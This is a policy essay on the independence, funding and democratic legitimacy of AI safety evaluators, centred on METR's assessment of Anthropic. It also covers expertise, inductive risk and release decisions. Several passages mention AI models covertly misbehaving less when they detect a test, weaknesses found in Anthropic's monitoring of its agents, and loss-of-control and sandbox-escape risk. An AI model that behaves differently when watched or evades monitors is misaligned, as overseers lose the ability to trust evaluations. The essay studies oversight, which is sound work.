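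METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, opened with a disclosure that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers. The public therefore got METR's conclusions without most of the grounds for them. METR had worked under worse terms in June, when its post about OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff, a condition disclosed at the top of the post (METR 2026).

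OpenAI's terms for its four assessors followed on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to send six people for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but agreed that they lacked employee-level access.

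The campaign against METR combined four complaints, although the evidence for each is different. The complaints were that its people are too close to the companies, that its money comes from the same sources, that everyone involved believes the same things, and that nobody voted for it.

### Friends and spouses

METR disclosed in one of its reports that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and thinks it understates the problem. This criticism is harder to dismiss than the New York Post's, because Gyges wants far tougher oversight of Anthropic than METR can supply.

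Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026. METR said Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) describes the wider AI safety world as a social scene in which friendships, grants and romances overlap, but rejects the idea of a secret society.

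Amodei's comparison with banking can be extended to auditors. In the United States, Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-X sets independence requirements for auditors of listed companies. It disqualifies an audit firm if the spouse of someone on the audit sits on the client's board, and it counts a parent body as part of the client. The Hugging Face investigation would have met that standard because Christiano's appointment to the board came later, but the investigator could not take part in another review of OpenAI while Christiano remained a member. The rule also bars anyone who moves from the client to the auditor from working on an audit that covers their time at the client. The former Anthropic employee could therefore work at METR but not review Anthropic's recent conduct.

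Gyges writes that accountants would also count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people under audit. The accounting rule specifically covers current partners, but not former partners, old housemates or friends. Those relationships fall under a general test of whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt the auditor's impartiality. Anyone at METR with close friends at Anthropic would probably fail that test. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. That is weaker than the accounting rule, under which disclosing a conflict isn't enough and the accountant must give up the audit.

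Accountants also distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance, and they need both. METR does better on independence in fact. METR's *Updates* record that in March 2026 a staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, which METR published. Reviewers can evidently find fault with their friends' work. But outsiders can't know which faults they let pass, which is why accountants care about the appearance of independence too.

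### Whose money it is

Bass (2026), in a post on X calling for a congressional investigation, wrote that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". That is false, because METR accepts no money from AI companies and turns away donations from employees of frontier companies. It does accept free tokens for using the companies' models. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

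Bass argues that METR cannot afford to let Anthropic fail because of where AI safety funding comes from. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, put his Anthropic shares into a foundation, Good Ventures. Bass says the shares rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and that the foundation pays for most of the AI safety world. He also says that alarming publicity helps Anthropic sell its models and win favourable regulation. On this account, both reassuring and frightening METR reports serve Anthropic, so no METR report could prove him wrong.

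Gyges traces the money more carefully. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main grant-maker for nonprofit work on AI, and its primary funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to that company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Coefficient funded that programme. Gyges suspects that everyone knew the money would reach METR but admits to having no proof. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it makes up about a seventh of the total.

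METR's donors link it more directly to Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested. METR's donor list includes Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt founded with his wife, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Tallinn's money. These donors may well give because they want severe tests, and METR's staff don't get richer when Anthropic's shares rise. Still, a nonprofit would hesitate before ruining a company in which its benefactors had invested early.

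An accountant may not own shares in a client or have significant business dealings with shareholders who have influence over it. It is debatable whether a gift from an early investor would count as such a dealing. METR is stricter about cash than accountants, who are paid by the companies they audit. Gyges objects that the free tokens METR receives are worth millions and are the main thing the companies sell. This objection seems right for some of the tokens. Tokens that METR uses to test a company's own model are a form of access, like an accountant's use of the client's books. Tokens for its other research are closer to a gift, and accountants may accept only trivial gifts from clients.

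Other evaluators' funding is open to similar objections. AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, also refuses cash from frontier companies but accepts free use of models from six technology companies, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a gift of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Anthropic adapted Epoch's index of model capabilities, and METR used Anthropic's version to measure how fast the company was moving. Consulting firms avoid relying on philanthropists by taking the developer's money. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and the consultancy each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic thought pooled or government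 funding would be better.

### Shared beliefs, and who works in the field

In its public mission statement, METR predicts that AI will probably be able to do most of what humans can do, and warns that people could lose control of it. Many people at Anthropic share this outlook.

*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which 70% leaned left, 68.8% were men and 75% were white, with an average age of 32.4. The respondents volunteered to take part, and many effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare, so these figures are only weak evidence about METR's staff. The size of the AI safety field is easier to estimate. In 2025, Stephen McAleese counted roughly 1,100 full-time workers worldwide at the organisations he could identify. That is a small field, though his method misses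 anyone who does the work under another name.

Transformer describes a survey from about 2024 that asked 17 prominent AI safety experts what mistakes their own community was making. One of the two main complaints was that it was too insular. Seventeen prominent people can't represent a whole field, but they had little reason to exaggerate this fault. One of them, the METR researcher Daniel Filan, remarked that if people terrified of climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, an observer might suspect that something had gone wrong.

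Step 1 is right that the reviewers are few and fairly alike, but their central fear is much more widely shared. Nolan and Forlini report a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The public differs from the reviewers in how it ranks that risk, which came last among its worries about AI in a 2025 Seismic poll.

Independence rules for accountants don't cover what they believe. Accountants can share a worldview without much harm because they work to detailed standards and another firm can repeat their work. Evaluators lack such standards, which leaves more room for their own assumptions. Anthropic acknowledged in its Accenture announcement that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found doubts about the field's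 science as well as its independence.

METR also designed an early version of the safety policies that many developers have since adopted, which require stronger safeguards as models become more capable. When it reviews a company that follows such a policy, it is partly judging its own idea. For a similar reason, accountants may not audit books that their own firm helped to prepare. METR's conflict here is more serious than the one Foundation for Freedom Online raised about its chief executive's support for open borders, because views on immigration have no bearing on whether a model can break into a computer.

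### No mandate, and no veto

Eagleman was right that neither Congress nor the voters chose METR, and METR has not claimed otherwise. In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it denied that it had audited GPT-4 or Claude and said it had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. Voters don't choose financial auditors either, but Congress requires listed companies to have an audit, and a public board inspects the audit firms and can punish them. METR has no such legal mandate, and no public body inspects it.

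Eagleman feared that Silicon Valley would put METR in charge of AI, whereas Gyges, starting from the same fact, complains that METR would have no authority. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, who works for the government, but Anthropic can dismiss METR whenever it likes. Gyges adds that METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands.

The November assessment supports Gyges on staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, holding some fifteen interviews and studying internal data. That was enough to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models (about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), but it would not be enough to verify that the whole company keeps its safety promises, which was the job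 Amodei described.

Step 2 therefore fails for METR. If METR concluded that an Anthropic model was too dangerous to release, Anthropic's executives would decide what to do. The public couldn't always check whether their reasons were good, because the company can redact the evidence.

Some proposals would change this. In June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were no longer enough. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, his plan would require qualified third parties to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and would let a government agency block or withdraw a model that failed. He compared it to the inspection of aircraft. The evaluators' findings would then have legal force, so step 2 would come close to being true, but Congress would first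 have to create the agency and could later abolish it. The bill from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, which would have government-assigned testers test models before release, has the same advantage of democratic control.

If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the planned Standards Authority the power to fine or exclude developers, as its model FINRA can do to stockbrokers, a private body would be deciding for others without a legal mandate. Eagleman's complaint would fit that body much better than it fits METR.

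### Would safety rules protect the largest companies?

Critics of METR often call the arrangement regulatory capture, in which a regulator is steered towards the interests of those it regulates. The classic statement of the idea is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". A few firms gain so much from a rule that keeps out competitors that they will pay lobbyists and politicians to get it, while each of their millions of customers loses too little to fight back. Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned many lorries, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from them.

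Bruce Yandle's 1983 article on bootleggers and Baptists, the source of Marc Andreessen's labels, explained how such rules win public support. The sincere campaigners make the rule respectable while the profiteers work quietly on its details, so the details are the place to look for capture. American clean-air rules of the late 1970s, for example, pushed new power stations to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned cleaner coal. Environmentalists had wanted cleaner air, and the rules let producers of dirty eastern coal keep their customers.

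METR fits neither theory well. A captured regulator needs the power to keep rivals out, and METR lacks it, so Gyges finds it odd to apply the term here. The worry about capture makes more sense for the mandatory rules that Anthropic supports.

There is good evidence that rules can help large companies even when that isn't their aim. When the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They dropped small suppliers more readily than large ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, and suppliers belonging to Google and Facebook gained share. Safety testing also has costs that are no lower for small companies, and a developer with thousands of employees can spare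 a team to host evaluators more easily than a start-up can.

American AI laws so far try to avoid that result. Lawfare notes that Amodei points to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which place their burdens on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups dispute that such thresholds spare them, and they may be right, since a large customer can demand the same paperwork from a small supplier even if the law doesn't. Still, a disclosure law with a revenue threshold is a poor way to keep out newcomers.

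The industry's spending also fits badly with a simple story of capture. Transformer reported that Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, had raised more than $75 million and claimed $140 million. The network campaigns for the industry, not for safety rules. The leaders of Nvidia and Meta, two of the largest companies in the world, opposed the executive order that would have given the government a part in the standards body. If safety rules reliably protected large companies, more of those companies would be asking for them.

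But Stigler's theory doesn't require a united industry. A company that already pays for heavy testing, as Anthropic does, gains when a law makes its rivals pay too. How much it gained would depend on the rule. One that applied only above a revenue threshold would give Anthropic little protection from start-ups. A licence that every developer needed before training a model would protect it much more, especially if the incumbents wrote the tests and certified the testers.

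## Which safety questions experts can settle and which they cannot

METR's critics mostly focused on who the reviewers were. Step 3 of the anti-elitist argument is that decisions about AI rest on value judgments, and that expertise gives nobody special standing to make them. That objection would apply even to an evaluator with no friends or donors in the industry. Whether it is right depends on the decision. A competent tester can settle some of the questions in a safety review. Others sound technical, but no practical test would answer them, and some aren't about facts at all.

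### Questions that cost too much to answer

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called a question trans-scientific if it can be stated in the language of science but science can't answer it. One of his examples was the effect of low doses of radiation on mutations in mice. American rules at the time allowed groups of people living near a nuclear plant an average radiation dose of about 170 millirems a year. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens doubles the mutation rate in mice. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the dose, 150 millirems would raise the rate by half a percent. Weinberg calculated that testing this directly would take about 8 billion mice at the usual 95% confidence level, or 195 million at 60%.

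He made a similar point about catastrophic reactor accidents. Engineers can combine the failure rates of a reactor's parts to estimate, for example, one accident in ten million years of operation. But they can't prove that they have thought of every way a reactor might fail, and checking the estimate against experience would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. American regulators and their critics later argued over such estimates for years.

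Weinberg also counted predicting what one particular person will do, and choosing which research deserves money, as trans-scientific. He admitted that these examples go beyond science in different senses, and those differences matter more than the shared label in a dispute about who should decide. With enough money, scientists could settle the question about mice, but not whether cheap electricity is worth a few extra cancers. The Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks wrote in a letter to the same journal, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, that he thought Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions it can't answer yet.

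AI testers also have trouble distinguishing between low rates of harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much evidence a clean test result provides. Suppose testers want to know whether a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts or once in 2,000. They try 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public test set, and see no harmful answers. That result is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or about 0.77, times as likely if the model has the higher rate. Someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a 44% chance.

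Common harms are much easier to test for. If the worse model misbehaves once in 100 attempts, 138 prompts without misbehavior are enough to halve the odds that testers are dealing with it. The number of prompts they need grows in inverse proportion to the rate of harm, so if the harm is rarer than about one in 72,000, even 100,000 prompts without misbehavior can't halve the odds. Nobody knows whether models help with biological weapons that rarely, but if they do, running more prompts won't show that a model is safe.

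Unlike Weinberg, testers can design a sharper test. Kaur gives the example of an attack that would work 90% of the time on a dangerous model and 10% of the time on a safe one. A single failed attempt would then be as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary prompts. The figures are illustrative, and for most real attacks nobody has measured either rate. A harmful answer that testers can reproduce is also strong evidence that the model can give one. Experts can therefore often show that a model is dangerous but seldom that it is safe, and critics are right to be suspicious of a reviewer who claims to have shown that a model will not cause a rare catastrophe.

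Weinberg thought that specialists facing a trans-scientific question had a duty to say where the science ends, and he blamed both sides of a dispute over low-level radiation for not admitting that nobody could resolve it. He still wanted scientists to settle whatever they could. For example, everyone agreed that a certain type of reactor would suffer a catastrophe if all its safety rods failed just as its turbine tripped and nobody had built in a further defence. He thought public debate about that would only cause confusion. But qualified experts disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail together, and he thought the public had a right to take part in that debate. Frontier models raise similar questions. Testers can find out what a model could do if it got past the software that monitors it, but it is much harder to say whether it will ever try to get past it.

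### How much evidence is enough

Specialists also make value judgments when they decide that they have enough evidence to call something a finding. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued this in his 1953 essay *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must judge whether it is strong enough to accept one, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Showing that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison should require much better evidence than showing that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of being wrong in such a decision "inductive risk".

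Rudner wrote about the moment when a scientist accepts a conclusion. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), found the same problem much earlier in the research. Her main case is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then looked for liver tumours. An expert re-examined the liver slides for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven pathologists did so again in 1990 at the paper industry's request. Each of the three readings gave a different tumour count. The seven pathologists often disagreed, so they voted, and they called four votes out of seven a consensus.

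If a pathologist in a dioxin study calls every doubtful growth harmless, some cancers will be missed and regulators may protect the public too little, while calling them all malignant may burden industry needlessly. Researchers can usually hide from the pathologist which animals received the chemical, but in this study the higher doses had visibly damaged the rats' livers. The choice of what to assume about low doses mattered even more. With 50 rats at each dose, the study couldn't detect an extra cancer in one rat out of 100, so scientists had to assume either that low doses were harmless or that they carried a small risk. Countries that assumed low doses were harmless allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't.

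AI evaluators make a similar choice when they grade answers. A model's instructions for growing a dangerous virus may be partly right, or right but too vague for a beginner to follow. Kaur points out that a stricter grader, who counts borderline answers as harmful, will record a higher rate of harmful answers from the same model.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave other people to act on it. This is good advice for evaluators, and METR followed something like it in November when it gave a range for how much Anthropic had sped up. It doesn't remove the problem, though. Douglas answers that scientists have already made many of the risky choices by the time they have a number to report, so officials never see those choices. Steele's *The scientist qua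 policy advisor makes value judgments* accepts some of the criticism of Rudner but argues that scientists who advise governments can't avoid value judgments in practice. Still, an outsider can do far more with a range and its stated assumptions than with the word "safe".

### A release decision in numbers

Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit B if it causes no harm and a loss L if it does, and that the probability of harm is p. The value of release is then (1 − p)B − pL on average. If withholding the model has a value of zero, releasing it is better than withholding it when p is below B/(B + L).

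Two evaluators who have studied the same model and agree that its probability of causing harm is between 0.5% and 2% can still disagree about whether to release it. If one thinks the loss would be ten times as large as the benefit, she would accept a probability of up to 1/11, or about 9%, and recommend release. If the other thinks the loss would be a thousand times as large, he would accept at most 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and want to hold the model back. Further tests to narrow the range wouldn't help, because each evaluator would give the same advice at any probability within it. They disagree about how large the loss would be relative to the benefit, although a newspaper might report that they disagree about how likely the harm is.

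Their disagreement might still be partly technical. If he expects an accident to kill more people than she expects, research could bring them closer together. But if they expect the same number of deaths and he gives those deaths more weight than she does against the convenience of millions of users, neither has a better claim because of their training. Step 3 is right about that kind of disagreement.

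Suppose both agree that the loss would be fifty times the benefit, so the limit is 1/51, or about 2%. She puts the probability of harm at 0.1% and he puts it at 20%. The expected value of release is then about 0.95B by her estimate and −9.2B by his. Because they share the same values, they need a better test rather than a moral debate.

Testing can change the decision to release a model only when the limit on acceptable risk falls within the range of probabilities that people still think possible. If that range is 0.5% to 2%, the limit falls within it when the loss is between 49 and 199 times the benefit. Below 49, everyone should favor release, and above 199, everyone should favor holding the model back. Whether a dispute is about facts or values therefore depends on both the evidence and the stakes, and the same two evaluators could disagree about facts one year and values the next.

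The calculation combines customers' benefits and strangers' losses into one sum, as if both fell on the same people, and leaves out what happens if a rival releases a similar model anyway. Some people would reject the whole approach because they think certain harms are unacceptable whatever the benefits. Governments and campaigners have proposed "red lines" for AI on roughly this basis, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea to the laws of war, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. Training in machine learning doesn't help people decide whether to think about risk in that way.

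### Sorting the questions in a review

Whether a model can do a particular task is a technical question. Testers set the task and count the successes, and others with access to the model can repeat the test. Testers' values affect which tasks they set, but that doesn't make the results a matter of opinion.

Experts can only partly settle whether a test result will hold in ordinary use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research on models that can tell when someone is testing them. When the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about their situation, covert misbehaviour went up, and when they introduced reasoning about being in a test, it went down. The good behaviour that testers see may therefore be partly an effect of the test. In its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute acknowledges that such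 tests depend on scenarios realistic enough to indicate how a model would behave in real use.

Researchers have started to measure part of this gap. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared traditional alignment tests with simulations of everyday use. Signs that a model suspected a test appeared roughly 100 to 1,000 times more often in the traditional tests than in real traffic, while the rates in the simulations were within 2.6 times the real ones. Technical work produced this big improvement, but how small the gap has to be before anyone relies on the result is a matter of inductive risk, so the question as a whole is mixed.

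How much risk is acceptable is a value question. International risk management standards treat it as a separate step, in which an organisation compares the estimated likelihood and severity of harm with criteria it set at the start. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies instead use capability thresholds and don't state how likely or how severe a harm they would accept. A company that sets a threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a weapon, has decided that a model just below it is safe enough for everybody, even though the threshold looks like a technical rule. This practice is better evidence for step 3 than anything in the campaign against METR, and it concerns the companies more than the outside evaluators.

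Who should bear the risk is also a value question. If a model makes it easier to attack computer networks, specialists can say that hospitals with old software will suffer most, but they have no special insight into whether it is fair to put those hospitals at risk so that programmers elsewhere can work faster.

### Being right and being in charge

The other half of step 3 is the claim that expertise confers no authority, even on people who do know best. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, calls the opposite view the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her knowledge alone doesn't give her the right to operate. That right comes mainly from the patient's consent.

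Some further premise is needed to get from knowing best to having a right to rule. Estlund proposes that a claim to know best can justify power only if all reasonable points of view could accept it. The more obvious premise is that whoever knows best may command everyone else. If one religion were true, that premise would let its followers rule over everyone who doubted it, and few people of any faith would accept this from a rival one. Estlund does not count crazy or vicious views as reasonable, but he admits that it would take work to say exactly where the boundary lies.

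Estlund had made this argument against the economist Bryan Caplan in a 2006 debate on the website Cato Unbound. Caplan thought economists understood policy better than most voters. Estlund answered that educated people might share a bias nobody had thought to look for, and that a reasonable citizen could worry about this without being able to prove it. The worry applies well to AI evaluators, and a citizen doesn't have to show that METR's reports are wrong before refusing to let METR rule.

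Caplan's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) replies that a panel of economists that blocks a tariff isn't so much bossing the majority around as stopping the majority from bossing consumers around. Likewise, an evaluator with the power to stop an AI release would be preventing a company from imposing a risk on strangers. Estlund responded in *On Bosses* (2006) that both the panel and the majority boss people, and that his question of what makes someone boss sometimes has a satisfactory answer. For an AI reviewer, a plausible answer would be a law that the legislature passed and can repeal, not the reviewer's greater knowledge of AI.

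Critics who borrow Estlund's phrase tend to leave out the rest of his book. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is mistaken, partly because trials are much better than chance at determining guilt. A coin toss would be just as fair, but nobody would accept its verdict. A legitimate way of deciding about AI models would therefore also have to be reasonably good at getting the facts right, and it is hard to see how any process could do that without testers.

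### Who counts as an expert

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) ask how far the right to take part in technical decisions should extend. They divide such decisions into two phases. In the political phase, everyone with a stake has a right to be heard, and people can vote or send a representative. In the technical phase, people earn a place by knowing something relevant, and they must use their expertise themselves rather than through a representative.

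Collins and Evans give formal qualifications little weight. They distinguish contributory expertise, the skill to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the understanding to discuss that work intelligently with people who do it. Their best-known case comes from the sociologist Brian Wynne, who studied sheep farmers in Cumbria after fallout from Chernobyl landed on their hills. The farmers knew how their sheep grazed and how rainwater ran off the land, but government scientists were reluctant to listen to them. Collins and Evans object to calling this "lay expertise", because the farmers were experts without certificates. If London financiers had bought the farms just before the disaster, they would have gained an owner's say in the political phase but none of the farmers' expertise.

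Sometimes their scheme calls for less public involvement. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a nuclear fuel flask in front of spectators and television cameras to show that the flasks were safe, and the flask survived. Other experts noticed that the organisers had taken the wheels off the flask's wagon and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Wheels or rails could have made the crash worse, but ordinary viewers couldn't have known to look for them. A company's public demonstration of its chatbot's safeguards could mislead people in the same way.

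If regulators applied the scheme to AI, a famous computer scientist who had never studied biological weapons would count as an ordinary citizen on that subject. A virologist would get a place in the technical phase, and so would a hobbyist with no degree who was good at breaking chatbots' safeguards. None of them would get an extra vote on how much risk is acceptable. Anti-elitists should like much of this, since it ignores credentials and lets everyone decide value questions, but it still reserves testing for people with the relevant skills.

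A review in American Scientist objected that the scheme makes sense when one specialty is unquestionably relevant but works less well when many compete. AI review has this problem because security engineers, biologists and sociologists all claim to understand the dangers. Their disagreement about whose knowledge is relevant is partly a disagreement about which harms matter most. Collins and Evans admit that they have almost nothing to say about how to choose between fields.

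### Can anyone separate the facts from the values?

Some critics will say this sorting is naive because facts and values can't be separated. Weinberg himself called it an oversimplification to say that scientists supply the means and politicians choose the ends. Douglas goes further and argues that scientists make value judgments in the laboratory too. If she is right, leaving facts to experts and values to the public would let experts make many of the value judgments unnoticed.

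Defenders of review can answer that most of the work is technical. In March, a METR staff member found holes in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, and confirming that they existed required no ethical judgment. Whether an agent broke out of its isolated computer system also has a yes-or-no answer. Douglas accepts that scientists have little reason to weigh the consequences of error when they have almost no chance of being wrong.

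The defenders are probably right about how evaluators spend most of their time, but the critics are right about the few judgments on which a release depends. For those judgments, evaluators can publish how they graded borderline answers and how a stricter grader would change the result, so that readers with different values can recalculate it. Step 3 has little force against evaluators who do this and leave the acceptable level of risk to somebody with a public mandate, but much more against those who announce that a model is safe and ask to be trusted.

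### The unsettled science of losing control

Experts' evidence falls furthest short of a verdict on loss of control, the danger that AI systems escape human direction. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that even "nascent" is a generous description of the science of this risk. She is an insider who works at METR, though she was writing for herself. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine the people in charge of it. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether their training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Even forecasts for the next few months are shaky, because nobody knows whether AI that improves itself will suddenly become far more capable.

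Cotra concludes that it is too early to talk mainly about "verifying" companies' safety claims, since most are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, which is hard now because sharing details in private raises legal and social problems. Readers could tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. Scientists outside the industry could also join the argument about standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but stand to gain much less from speed than people inside it. She expects that with their help the industry would settle on a very different balance between speed and safety. This comes close to conceding step 3, because it implies that the present balance partly reflects the interests of the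 people who set it.

Cotra wanted readers not to have to rely on METR's judgment, but METR has found this hard to achieve. She says that its report on the Hugging Face attack got "pretty far", although it left out the investigators' prompts and code. Six weeks after her essay, METR published its assessment of Anthropic with most of the key evidence redacted, so readers had to rely on METR's judgment.

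Her account strengthens the objection to deferring to evaluators on this subject. If nobody has a settled method, an evaluator's statement that the risk of losing control is low is an educated opinion, and outsiders may fairly ask what the evaluator assumed and whether they were more afraid of overstating the risk or understating it. Some of the uncertainty may be permanent, because the chance of losing control of AI depends on how companies and governments respond to warnings. Collins and Evans describe a similar problem in sciences such as the study of global warming, where the outcome depends on what people decide to do about it.

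The same uncertainty weakens the case for getting rid of review. When evaluators' estimates of the risk run from 0.1% to 20%, and the loss would be fifty times the benefit, better evidence is more valuable than it would be if they agreed. The uncertainty also doesn't strengthen the case for letting executives decide alone. A company that releases a model is acting on some estimate of the risk, even an unwritten one, and a critic who says experts don't know the risk can't also be confident that it is small.

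## What makes a decision by appointed experts undemocratic

Doubt about the size of a risk doesn't settle who may decide to run it. According to steps 4 and 5 of the anti-elitist argument, that takes public authorisation and accountability, and AI review has neither. Critics usually compress these steps into the word "undemocratic", which can mean at least five things:

- no elected body gave the decision-makers their authority;
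- nobody can make them explain themselves and impose consequences;
- the people affected cannot challenge the decision;
- the decision goes against what most people want;
- the public took no part in making it.

Five American examples come out very differently on these tests.

| Decision-maker | Mandate from an elected body | Accountability | Right of challenge | Match with public wishes | Public participation |
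|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank setting interest rates | Yes | Partial, through hearings in Congress | Almost none | Often poor | None |
| Trial jury | Yes | None for the verdict | Against convictions only | Not a goal | Yes, by lottery |
| Air-accident investigator | Yes | To the president and Congress | Limited | No sign of conflict | Airlines and manufacturers, not passengers |
| AI company releasing a model | None needed | To its own board and owners | In court, after harm | Doubtful | None |
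| Voluntary AI evaluator | None | To no public body | Public criticism | Probably good | None |

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has a clear mandate, because Congress created it in 1913 and can rewrite its instructions. Its chair answers questions in Congress twice a year. But a homeowner whose mortgage becomes more expensive after a rate rise cannot appeal the decision. Congress wanted some of this distance from the public, since politicians facing an election are tempted to keep interest rates low.

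The jury is hard to reconcile with step 4. Jurors give no reasons for their verdicts, and judges have had no power to punish them for a verdict since an English case of 1670. Yet few people call juries undemocratic, partly because jurors are ordinary citizens who go home after one trial. Holding jurors accountable would also make their verdicts worse, because a juror who feared punishment would vote to please whoever could punish him. Step 4 is therefore too strong. The public must be able to change the institution, as legislators can change the rules on juries, but it need not be able to punish every decision-maker for every decision.

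The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, does work much like METR's. It finds out what went wrong and recommends changes, and regulators and airlines decide whether to make them. Unlike METR, the board is backed by an Act of Congress and has the legal power to demand evidence. A critic who calls METR undemocratic because it has no mandate is right, but should also welcome Congress turning it into something like the board.

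### Why experts should need permission

If experts would decide better than the public, why do they need the public's authority? *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of answer. Some defenders of democracy argue that it gives better results, while others argue that ruling people without a justification they could accept is wrong even when the results are good. The paper is about who should choose the values that AI systems follow, but the distinction applies just as well to safety review.

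The best-known argument from results is the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If voters judge independently and each is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9%. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority of 101 will be right just 16% of the time. Real voters also read the same news, so their mistakes are correlated. Steingrüber and Baum add that experts could vote among themselves and claim the same benefit, and that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer to find. It therefore helps least on questions of value, where ordinary citizens have their best claim to decide.

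The political scientist Robert Dahl made a stronger argument in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He called rule by a specially qualified minority "guardianship", after the rulers in Plato's *Republic*. Its defenders argue that governing takes competence and that the few people who have enough of it should rule. Dahl agreed that competence is necessary but divided it into technical knowledge and moral competence, which means understanding what is good for people and reliably wanting to bring it about. Nuclear strategists knew far more than other people about missiles, but their training didn't make them better judges of how many deaths a country should risk to deter an attack.

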